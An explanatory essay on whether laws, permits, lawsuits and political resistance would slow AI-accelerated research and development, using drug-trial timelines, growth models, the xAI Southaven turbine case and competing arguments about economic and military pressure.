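# Would law and politics slow AI-driven research and development, or give way to economic and military pressure?

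## Which barriers stand between advanced AI and faster research?

Research and development (R&D) is finding new knowledge and turning it into usable products and processes. Companies now give AI systems a growing share of that work, especially writing software, and the largest AI developers want to automate AI research itself. Some researchers expect this to lead to accelerated R&D, meaning R&D that runs much faster because AI systems do a large share of it. But research requires more than thinking. A company must test a new drug on people before selling it, and a data centre needs land and electricity. Governments, courts and neighbours can hold up any of these.

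A barrier here is a law, an approval requirement, a lawsuit or organised political resistance that delays, limits or forbids an activity. It holds if it still changes what people do once they have strong reasons to remove it or get round it. The literature on fast AI progress contains little discussion of how much such barriers would slow accelerated R&D, or whether they would hold once large profits or military advantage were at stake. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives half a dozen words to the time needed to comply with regulation, listing it with slow experiments and supply chains among the reasons why even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

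### How much research AI already does

The best figures come from AI research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work measured had reached the next level, where the system would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. The 26% is a rough number because Anthropic derived the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages.

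OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents finish, on average, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the longest for any public model is 27 hours. The tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam,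 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal records from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than one would expect from METR's chart.

Doing a quarter of the work does not imply any particular speed-up. METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much faster its research was going. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the gain to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check this very well, because Anthropic removed from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

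### What "a century in a decade" means

The claim that makes this subject urgent goes far beyond a twofold speed-up in one company's AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. All the technology one would expect by 2125, if progress continued at the pace of the last hundred years, would arrive within ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade starting in 1925. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

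Making ten times as much progress in a decade would take far more than ten times the research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or close to one doubling a year. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. They forecast that once AI systems together match the world's human researchers, AI research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in the following decade, even if training runs stopped getting bigger. If that forecast is roughly right, the growth would exceed the requirement by a factor of about 1,000.

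The claim is about an average across all fields, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the world could get a century's worth of progress with none in medicine, if mathematics, computing and other fields that need few experiments advanced fast enough. The tenfold allowance covers experiments and equipment but does not separately account for permits and lawsuits.

Their forecast also assumes that nobody agrees to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, and President Trump dismissed the fears behind the proposal as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

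### Who has to give permission

Suppose an AI company trains a better model, and a drug company uses it to find, test and sell a new medicine.

The first stage, research inside the AI company, requires almost no outside permission. No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before training a model. The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force, but Article 2(8) (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, interprets this as exempting all of training, from the first experiments to the final adjustments. The exclusion was deliberate, since the Act's preamble states that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine R&D. It does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Act may start to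 apply once a company uses a model in its own business. California and New York have passed laws that mention internal use, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) shows that these laws require summaries and incident reports, which a company can file without stopping its work.

Governments first become involved when a developer needs chips for training. An American company can buy advanced chips at home without a licence, but the US Commerce Department controls their export to China. The chips need a building, so a local government has to approve the use of the land, and a utility has to agree to supply the power. If the developer generates its own electricity with gas turbines, a large plant needs an air permit under the federal Clean Air Act, usually from a state regulator, before construction starts. The permit requires the operator to cut emissions with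 the best available technology, as determined by regulators, for as long as the plant runs.

Once the model is trained, the drug company can search for promising molecules on a computer, again without asking anyone's permission. Laboratory work is more regulated. In the United States, a review committee must approve animal experiments at any institution that takes federal health-research money, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

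Rules on testing with human subjects are another barrier. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial from starting. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and each participant must consent. Kwon and Casper contrast drugs with AI because the FDA sees the trial protocol before testing begins, whereas an AI developer can build and use a system for months without any regulator knowing it exists.

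Finally, the company needs FDA approval to sell the medicine, and the agency can inspect the factory that makes it. Regulators in other countries make their own decisions.

Research needs more permission as it moves from computers to land, animals and human bodies. AI helps most at the start, where hardly anyone can block the work. The later stages are more likely to contain a bottleneck, a step that can't be sped up as much as the others and so limits the whole process. But much R&D never reaches those stages. A better compiler or a mathematical proof goes almost straight from the first stage to its users, so a country could block every new drug and still see rapid progress in software.

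### Kinds of barrier

The FDA's rule requires prior approval, which makes an activity illegal until an authority permits it. This puts the burden on the applicant, who loses time whenever the authority does nothing.

When a law bans a kind of research outright, researchers cannot apply for permission to do it. A British act of 1990, for example, forbids them to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days, whatever their reasons.

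Liability and litigation mostly come into play after someone claims that an activity has broken the law or done harm. A court may then award money or issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. A rich company can pay damages and continue, but it has to obey an order to switch its machines off. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, is suing Elon Musk's AI company xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that it says are running without air permits. The suit seeks a halt to the turbines and a penalty for every day of violation, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, one of the law firms representing the plaintiffs.

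Political resistance has no legal force of its own. It works by persuading someone who holds one of the other powers to use that power, and it often fails. Residents discussed the Southaven turbines at a public meeting on February 17, 2026. Mississippi issued the site an air permit three weeks later, one week after the White House hosted a discussion of the project (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*).

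### Four ways a barrier stops working

Lawmakers can repeal a barrier, and officials or judges can exempt an activity from it. The people it restricts can move the activity somewhere the rule does not apply, or they can refuse to comply. The Southaven plant is a useful case for examining each of these.

Legal barriers fail most plainly when companies do not comply with them. In April 2026, after the state had issued a permit, the NAACP sued xAI over turbines at Colossus 2 that it says still had none. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the complaint alleges at least 27 such turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law there. The sequence is clearer at the company's earlier site in Memphis, Tennessee, where more than 30 turbines powered the data centre for over a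 year before xAI received a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. The rule still had some effect, as xAI removed 20 turbines from that site and obtained permits for the remaining 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

xAI's defence in Southaven was an exemption. Its turbines sit on flatbed trailers, and the company argued that this made them mobile and so free of the permit requirement. Mississippi's environmental regulator had taken much the same view in July 2025. On October 30, 2026 the federal judge Debra Brown rejected it. The argument had lasted long enough for xAI to install the turbines and run them.

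Two arguments in the case would have weakened the Clean Air Act without repealing it. The Act lets private citizens sue polluters when regulators do not act. xAI argued that such suits are unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department, citing national security among other reasons, claimed it could end them on its own authority. Brown rejected the Justice Department's argument on October 19 and xAI's on October 30. If either had succeeded, the permit rule would have remained law, but enforcement would have been left to the same officials who had seen no need for a permit. State and local laws can also be displaced through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides them with its own law.

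The turbines stand in Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from the Tennessee data centre they power, so the decision fell to Mississippi's regulator. Whether xAI chose the site for that reason is unknown. A company can also relocate farther away, to a regulatory haven, a place that attracts an activity by permitting what other places restrict.

### Delay and prevention

All of these barriers cause delays, but only some prevent an activity. An applicant for an air permit usually expects to build eventually, perhaps with cleaner equipment. A ban prevents the activity while it lasts, which may not be long. A delay can also end a project if it goes on until investors give up, and a ban that lawmakers lift after five years has only delayed the activity.

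A delay matters more when the rest of the field is moving quickly. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that leading models can handle grows about tenfold in the year a developer spends waiting for electricity. A cement works that waited a year for a permit would lose a year of sales, but an AI developer could lose its place among the leaders, which gives it far more reason to start the turbines first and argue about the permit later. The NAACP has asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continues. Earthjustice said after the October 30 ruling that the judge had not yet ruled on that request.

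## How much would a barrier slow research if it held?

Even if no lawmaker repealed a barrier and no company found a way around one, research could still speed up a lot. The size of the speedup would depend on what share of the work stayed slow and whether faster work elsewhere could make up for it.

### Speeding up part of a project

When AI speeds up one part of a project, the other parts limit the gain. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out by how much. If AI makes a share p of a project's time s times faster, then

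speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The first term in the brackets is the time AI doesn't shorten, and the second is the time the rest takes once AI has sped it up. If AI does half of a two-year project ten times faster, the project takes 1.1 years, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed, because the other half would still take a year.

Drug development is a good test because its later stages are slow and the law requires most of them. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, give average stage lengths from earlier work by Paul and colleagues. Discovery takes 4.5 years, preclinical testing in laboratories and animals takes one, the three phases of trials in people take 6.5, and submission to launch takes 1.5, for a total of 13.5 years. If AI speeds up only discovery and preclinical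 testing, which together take 5.5 years, p is 0.41.

| What changes | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work become ten times faster | 8.55 | 1.6 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time at all | 8 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold faster laboratory, and no wait between submission and launch | 7.05 | 1.9 |
| Tenfold faster laboratory, and trials and review take half as long | 4.55 | 3.0 |
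| Tenfold faster laboratory, and all trials together take one year | 3.05 | 4.4 |

Abolishing the regulator's review of new drugs would save relatively little time, because trials take much longer. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs spent a median of 75 months in trials and six months in the approval phase.

It is debatable how much of the trial time counts as a barrier, because a careful company would run some of the trials even if the law didn't require them. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Its final-phase trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent and researchers have to wait for enough of them, whatever the law says. Some trials go much faster. *Factors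 associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports a median of 7.3 years of clinical development for the medicines it covers, but eight months for the two fastest, both COVID-19 vaccines. Unlike osteoporosis trials, those took place in a pandemic, which gave them plenty of infections to count and gave everyone involved a reason to hurry.

The one-year figure in the last row of the table comes from Amodei, who speculated in an interview that trials would take about that long once AI designed better drugs. Teslo argues that he confused a drug's chance of passing its trial with the time the trial takes. A better drug is more likely to pass, but the company still has to recruit patients and wait for results. If Amodei turned out to be right, review would matter much more than it does now, because the 1.5 years from submission to launch, if unchanged, would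 grow from 11% of the timeline to half.

Newer figures make the gain from AI look smaller. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, trials and review took about 10.5 years in 2011–2020. If the laboratory work before them took the same 5.5 years, doing that work ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.4.

But the answer also depends on where the timeline starts. *Timelines of translational science* puts the median time from a technology's beginnings to the first drug approval at 36 years, with about eight of those between the first trial and approval. If AI could do the other 28 years' work ten times faster, the whole process would go 3.3 times faster. The tenfold assumption is generous, since those 28 years surely include many slow experiments, but the calculation suggests that a timeline starting with a company's own project leaves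 out much of the research that AI could speed up.

### Delay and throughput

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, so a fixed delay in each project doesn't necessarily reduce the number of products that arrive each year. Suppose trials and review always take eight years, and companies start testing 200 drugs a year instead of 100. The number of drugs reaching the market each year stays the same for eight years, then doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that fixed lags of a few years could postpone the start of a decade with a century's worth of progress, but would not prevent it.

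AI could also increase the number of new drugs without shortening their development. Only 12.8% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases, according to figures cited by Schuhmacher and colleagues. If better drug design doubled that share, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many medicines.

This stops working when trial capacity is scarce. If hospitals could run 1,000 trials at once and each took five years, 200 would finish every year however many drugs were waiting. Lengthening each trial to ten years would cut that to 100. There is little evidence on how close the world is to such a limit. The consultancy Bain & Company's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that more than half of trial sites say they are short of capacity, and that trial timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade. Axios' *How AI is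 supercharging drug development* (2026) cites survey data suggesting that the number of drug programmes could grow by a little over 10% in three to five years. Nobody has tested how the trial system would handle a tenfold increase.

Waiting also reduces output when each project needs the results of the one before. Teslo thinks this is true of drug design. AI systems there learn mostly from data on cells and animals, which predict human biology poorly. Better systems need data from trials in people, which arrive no faster than the trials do. If preparing a drug for trials took a tenth of today's 5.5 years, a laboratory could prepare 14 more, one after another, before the first had got through trials and review. It would have to design most of them without knowing whether the first one worked.

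In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a general version of this problem, in which AI first does the work that can run in parallel. Extra effort then helps less and less, until almost everything has to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. Ten million times more research effort would then make technology advance only about 13 times faster. That still exceeds their tenfold target, but the estimate doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear".

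Finally, a long wait discourages companies from starting. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise R&D investment by 7 to 23%. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for osteoporosis, and 84% of its final-phase trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development, which Teslo attributes to the size and length of the trials.

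### Tasks reserved for people

Some rules require a person to do the work, however long it takes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, mention possible laws against using AI in courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. They also give a formula for what happens to output when AI takes over every task except a share f. They developed it for tasks that AI can't do cheaply, but it works equally well for tasks that AI isn't allowed to do. Output rises by a factor of

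f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Here ρ measures how well tasks substitute for one another. It is negative when tasks need each other, and the more negative it is, the less doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

The formula combines two gains. People who used to work across all the tasks can now work only on the reserved ones, so each reserved task gets 1/f times as much labour. Output rises further because so much of the automated work now gets done that it no longer limits output.

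If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, moving people multiplies output by 10 and abundance multiplies it by another 10, so output rises 100-fold. If f is 0.25 and ρ is −2, the factors are 4 and 2, so output would still rise 8-fold under a rule that reserved a quarter of all tasks for people.

The first case is closer to the evidence that Erdil and Besiroglu use. They start from estimates of how easily machines substitute for workers in the US economy, which imply values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14, and they consider values below −2 probably too low. But those estimates describe what firms can do with machinery. When a statute requires a doctor's signature, extra chemistry cannot replace it, so the pessimistic values look more realistic for legal requirements. If nothing substitutes for anything else, the formula gives 1/f, which is also what Amdahl's law gives for an infinitely fast AI.

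The 100-fold figure also assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI contributed only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force. The table applies their model to limited amounts of AI labour, counting one AI worker as one person.

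| AI workers per human worker | Rise in output, no tasks reserved | A tenth reserved, ρ = −1 | A quarter reserved, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 99 | 100-fold | 55-fold | 8-fold |
| 999 | 1,000-fold | 92.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100-fold | 8-fold |

With nine AI workers per person, reserving a tenth of tasks for people doesn't reduce output, because people can do that tenth while AI does the rest. With 999, the same rule prevents more than 90% of the possible output. So a rule that seems harmless while AI is scarce can greatly reduce output later, even if the rule stays the same. That would also increase the incentive to repeal it.

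These gains depend on people being able to move into the reserved tasks. A programmer can't become a surgeon in a year, and licensing rules may keep newcomers out. If nobody could move, the 100-fold gain would shrink to 10-fold and the 8-fold gain to 2-fold. Extra people also can't do much to shorten a waiting period, such as a five-year patient follow-up.

The formula also gives the size of a one-off rise, but not how quickly it comes. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output growing by 30% a year or more. For growth to average 30% a year, a 100-fold rise would have to arrive within about 17 years, and an 8-fold rise within about eight. They accept that long delays could keep growth below the threshold throughout.

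### Human bottlenecks in AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies almost the same mathematics to AI research, asking whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. For that to happen, both capability and efficiency have to improve quickly enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it already does.

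If only people can do some of the tasks, research output has a ceiling no matter how much AI labour there is. Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling is the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's, in different symbols. If a tenth of tasks are left to people, Tadepalli's central assumption about how well research tasks substitute for one another gives a ceiling of about 370 times what the human researchers could do alone. The lowest value in Tadepalli's range for substitutability gives 10 times, and the highest gives about 760,000. This range is too wide to show whether reserving a tenth of AI research for people would be crippling or barely noticeable.

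Tadepalli's own results depend much less on that number, because the human-only share keeps shrinking in the model. Each time the length of tasks AI can handle doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. AI progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the runs. Slow progress in efficiency was the only obstacle in another 37%, and human-only tasks were the only obstacle in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and mostly cover a time when AI did little of the research.

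A law could change this result by requiring people to always do some fixed share of the work, such as approving each new experiment. The ceiling would then stay where it was, and progress in the model would eventually slow down, however efficient AI became. But research might grow a hundredfold before it got near the ceiling.

Slowing efficiency gains would take effect sooner. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a factor of more than 2, so on that estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent it. At the top of the estimate's 95% range, the returns would have to fall by about 60%.

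The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Those experiments run in data centres, which need permits, so the model may omit the point where law affects AI research most.

### Do fast fields need the slow ones?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the average across fields because a limit on one field need not limit progress as a whole. If a fifth of all research made no progress, the rest would have to go 12.5 times as fast for the average to be ten times as fast. That might be easy with enough AI researchers.

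They add the caveat that a field that improves very fast can become a smaller part of the economy, because people don't want unlimited amounts of what it makes. By their account, farming employed most American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of the country's output. If mathematics and software shrank in the same way, their rapid progress would count for less and less in the average, and slow fields like medicine would count for more.

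Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model tasks as links in a chain, so that the scarcest one limits output. If AI continues the patterns of the past 70 years, US growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last of the tasks. In this model, a law that permanently reserved even a few essential tasks for people would prevent that explosion. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links.

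The disagreement is mainly about how far thinking can replace the other inputs to research. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation in which enough thinking can always compensate for a lack of equipment and experiments. If the world cut its physical research to a hundredth, their equation implies that about seven times as much thinking would make up the loss. That is plausible for some kinds of engineering, where simulations are good, but hard to believe for a drug trial. Jones and Tonetti, like Erdil and Besiroglu, assume much weaker substitution, which is why their models produce ceilings when people keep a share of the tasks.

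Some evidence suggests that fields depend on one another. *Technology networks* compares fields of patenting that reinforce one another with fields outside that group. Fields in the group averaged about twice as many patent applications as the others at the start of the period studied, and about ten times as many by 2011. They may innovate more because they build on each other's work, or fields with more patenting may form more connections. The comparison also doesn't separate regulated fields from unregulated ones.

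Dependence between fields can speed up research as well as slow it, because fast progress in one field can help others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that make one another more productive. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation keeps spreading fast enough. But a law that reserves tasks for people would stop automation from spreading, at least in the fields it covers.

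So the averaging argument is sound for some fields and weak for others. Mathematics needs almost nothing from regulated research. MacAskill and Moorhouse list computational biology among the fields that could race ahead, but if Teslo is right about the shortage of human data, the parts that matter for medicine can't get very far ahead of clinical trials. AI research is somewhere in between. Researchers don't need a permit to devise a better algorithm, but they need chips and electricity to test it. If local governments stopped approving new data centres, AI companies could keep using their existing machines and would notice the shortage gradually, as their experiments came to need more computing power.

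## Why expect barriers to give way, and why expect them to last?

A rule that reserves even a few tasks for people becomes very expensive once AI labour is plentiful, so powerful groups will oppose it. People disagree about whether those groups would win. They argue mostly from incentives and analogies, because few if any governments have had to choose between keeping a rule and a tenfold rise in output.

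### The pull of very large gains

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has thought about cheap human-level AI for about 20 years, argues that the barriers would mostly give way. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes an economy in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work and output might double every few months. He accepts that rich countries are good at blocking construction. Legal limits on building have pushed housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But another block of flats makes a city only slightly richer, whereas in Shulman's scenario, Americans who kept the barriers to AI would be giving up average incomes of $1 million or $10 million a year.

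He also thinks that one permissive place would be enough. His example is the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by welcoming investors. A regulatory haven like this could multiply its income a hundredfold, then expand into its trading partners, the oceans and eventually space. Governments with stricter rules would see the gains they were missing and relax their rules.

The haven would still depend on those governments for a while. It would have to import advanced chips, and the United States already restricts where those can go. It would also need customers who were allowed to use what it made. An American company couldn't sell a drug invented in Abu Dhabi until the FDA approved it. The argument works better for software, mathematical proofs and engineering designs, which a country can export without a foreign regulator's approval.

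AI should also make it cheaper to comply with rules or change them. Shulman expects "unlimited cheap lawyers" to deal with the paperwork, and AI advisers to help officials, politicians and voters adjust. Even so, a drug company that could write its trial application in an afternoon would still have to wait for the FDA. Opponents could also hire the same lawyers, so a neighbour who can't afford to sue a data centre today could afford it then. In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate with Besiroglu from 2023, the economist Matt Clancy suggests that advanced AI might do little for politics except start an arms race between parties and interest groups.

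### Deciding before the gains are visible

Clancy's main objection is that the political argument assumes its own conclusion. Huge profits can overcome regulation only if AI becomes powerful enough to produce them. If scarce data, slow experiments or the regulations themselves keep AI weaker than that, both profits and the pressure on politicians will stay ordinary. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this connection, writing that regulation might face fewer obstacles if AI has smaller economic effects than their models predict.

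This matters because officials have to decide early. A county votes on a data centre years before anyone knows what researchers will discover with it. Uncertainty can make even an enormous gain worth much less to voters. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that relaxing a rule will make them 100 times richer, and that otherwise nothing will change. Their expected income would roughly double. But if each doubling of income is worth about the same to them, a common assumption in economics, the chance is worth only as much as a guaranteed pay rise of 4.7%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year delivers that in a little over two years, and some people would give up that much income to avoid living next to a gas turbine.

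By the same calculation, if a successful haven persuaded voters that the chance was 50%, they would value the prospect as much as a guaranteed tenfold rise in income. So Shulman could be right that barriers fall once people see what they are missing, and Clancy could still be right that this takes a long time.

### Nuclear power or nuclear weapons?

Sceptics usually cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops as valuable technologies that governments have restricted. Shulman thinks both are poor comparisons with AI. Nuclear power could have made electricity somewhat cheaper and the air much cleaner, but it wouldn't have transformed the countries that adopted it. France gets a large share of its electricity from reactors at low cost, yet it can't undercut fossil fuels by a factor of ten and supply the whole world by shipping the energy abroad as hydrogen. A few permissive countries therefore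 capture only a small part of the possible benefit, and Shulman says much the same of modified crops. No country loses a war because it built too few civilian reactors. He adds that neither technology disappeared, since many reactors are still running and farmers plant modified crops widely.

Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar distinction and base a forecast on it. Arms control has been imperfect and hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, because the countries that wanted them had strong reasons to get them. They expect similar results from attempts to restrain AI, and judge it "unlikely" that regulating AI's training and deployment will block explosive growth. They accept that regulation may delay AI's effects but doubt that it could keep growth near its historical rate for several decades, so a ten-year delay would be consistent with their forecast.

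Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, people can delay it but can't give it up. They say nuclear power could be held back because coal, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for about the same price. They argue that human cloning isn't a counterexample, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and became feasible only about a generation ago.

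These exceptions make the theory hard to test. Whenever a restriction lasts, the theory's defenders can say that the technology had a substitute or paid off too slowly. They also have a stake in the answer. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and argues that societies can influence which technologies they develop first. Even if every technology arrives eventually, the order and the dates could matter a great deal.

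In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare civilian AI to nuclear power. A country that lets companies use unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself, so they see no obvious reason for countries to compete by lowering their standards. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of local accidents produced a backlash that held nuclear power back.

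They explicitly leave out military AI, however, where Shulman thinks the pressure would be greatest. Which analogy is better depends on how the AI is used. A hospital that wants to replace its radiologists with AI can keep the radiologists instead, and its own patients would suffer from the AI's mistakes. An army that wants AI to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers may have no substitute. But the same model might do both jobs, which would make it hard for a government to slow the first use while speeding up the second.

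### What a head start is worth

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, by the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether coming second would be a disaster. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. An article in Lawfare adds that AI has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. Even before computers, weapons spread quickly to rival countries, and digital technologies are easier to copy.

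This is less reassuring the faster economies grow. Suppose two countries are equally rich and one starts growing a year before the other. At 2% a year, the leader ends up 2% richer. If economies double every year, it ends up twice as rich, and if they double every month, 4,096 times as rich. Copying helps the follower by shortening the lag, but even a three-month lag would leave the leader 19% richer if economies doubled every year and eight times as rich if they doubled every month. The Astral Codex Ten argument rests on the explicit assumption that AI is no more important than electricity or cars, so it doesn't address the case that worries Shulman.

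His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that growth this fast might limit itself. People who had become 10 or 100 times richer within a few years would have much more to lose, and rich people usually spend more on safety. Better technology might also help countries check whether others were keeping their promises. Shulman agreed that even an enthusiast for growth might prefer an economy that doubled every year to one that doubled every month. But a country that slowed down alone would also have reason to fear others pulling ahead. He also expects voters to demand more growth once they know it could soon cure the diseases that are killing people.

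Even so, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that there could be a "significant slowdown" if the great powers agreed on ways to reduce the fear of a sudden military advantage. He stressed that this would be hard, because any country can restrict nuclear power by itself, whereas holding back AI would take all the great powers. He didn't give a probability, and offered to argue about figures anywhere from 10% to 90%.

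This is a large concession, because it makes his forecast depend on diplomacy. Slower growth would also make an agreement easier to keep. If economies normally doubled once a year, a country that cheated for a year would double its economy. But if they doubled every month, a year would be far too long for other countries to take to discover the cheating.

### Can a limit on training last?

Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways governments could slow AI's economic effects. They could restrict very large training runs or make them more expensive, forbid some uses of AI without human supervision, or use intellectual property law to keep data away from developers. Large training runs need so much hardware that inspectors could find them. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought a limit on runs above roughly 10^27 computing operations would be enforceable "for some time".

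Stopping large training runs would get harder as training gets cheaper. Algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months by one estimate from computer vision, and every nine months by another. At those rates, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train would take only 10^26 after about four and a half years or two and a half years, respectively. Cheaper hardware adds to this. In Clancy and Besiroglu's debate, Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year, so a $100 million run would cost around $10,000 ten years later. A government that wanted to stop such runs would then have to monitor hobbyists as well as data centres.

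Kapoor and Narayanan agree with much of this, although they expect AI to change society slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that restrictions on access to powerful models would keep eroding. The techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match the best models within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license new models and limit those that anyone can download. They warn that the government's demands would grow as the technology advanced.

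Cheaper training undermines barriers to accelerated R&D less than it seems to. A hobbyist who can train a model that was once the best still can't run a million copies of it, and accelerated research needs those copies. Running them takes enough chips, land and electricity for officials to notice, at least until hardware becomes far more efficient. Cheaper training also doesn't weaken rules about how AI is used. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, an inspector can check the signatures however little the software cost.

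### Who loses, and how well they organise

A rule that harms the public slightly and protects one group's livelihood often survives, because the group fights for it and hardly anyone else notices. *Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that as AI automates professional work, the threatened professionals will pressure politicians. Their stated complaints may have little to do with jobs, and the post suggests that the result may be many separate rules that together slow the technology down.

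A commenter on the same post replied that organised minorities win when the public has little at stake. Lawyers, for example, could defeat an innovation that would ruin them but raise growth only slightly. The commenter argued that AI could greatly benefit nearly everyone, including people whose jobs it threatens, and so expected no coalition to stop it unless fear of AI itself became an important political issue. The commenter also thought the US government would fear giving China the lead.

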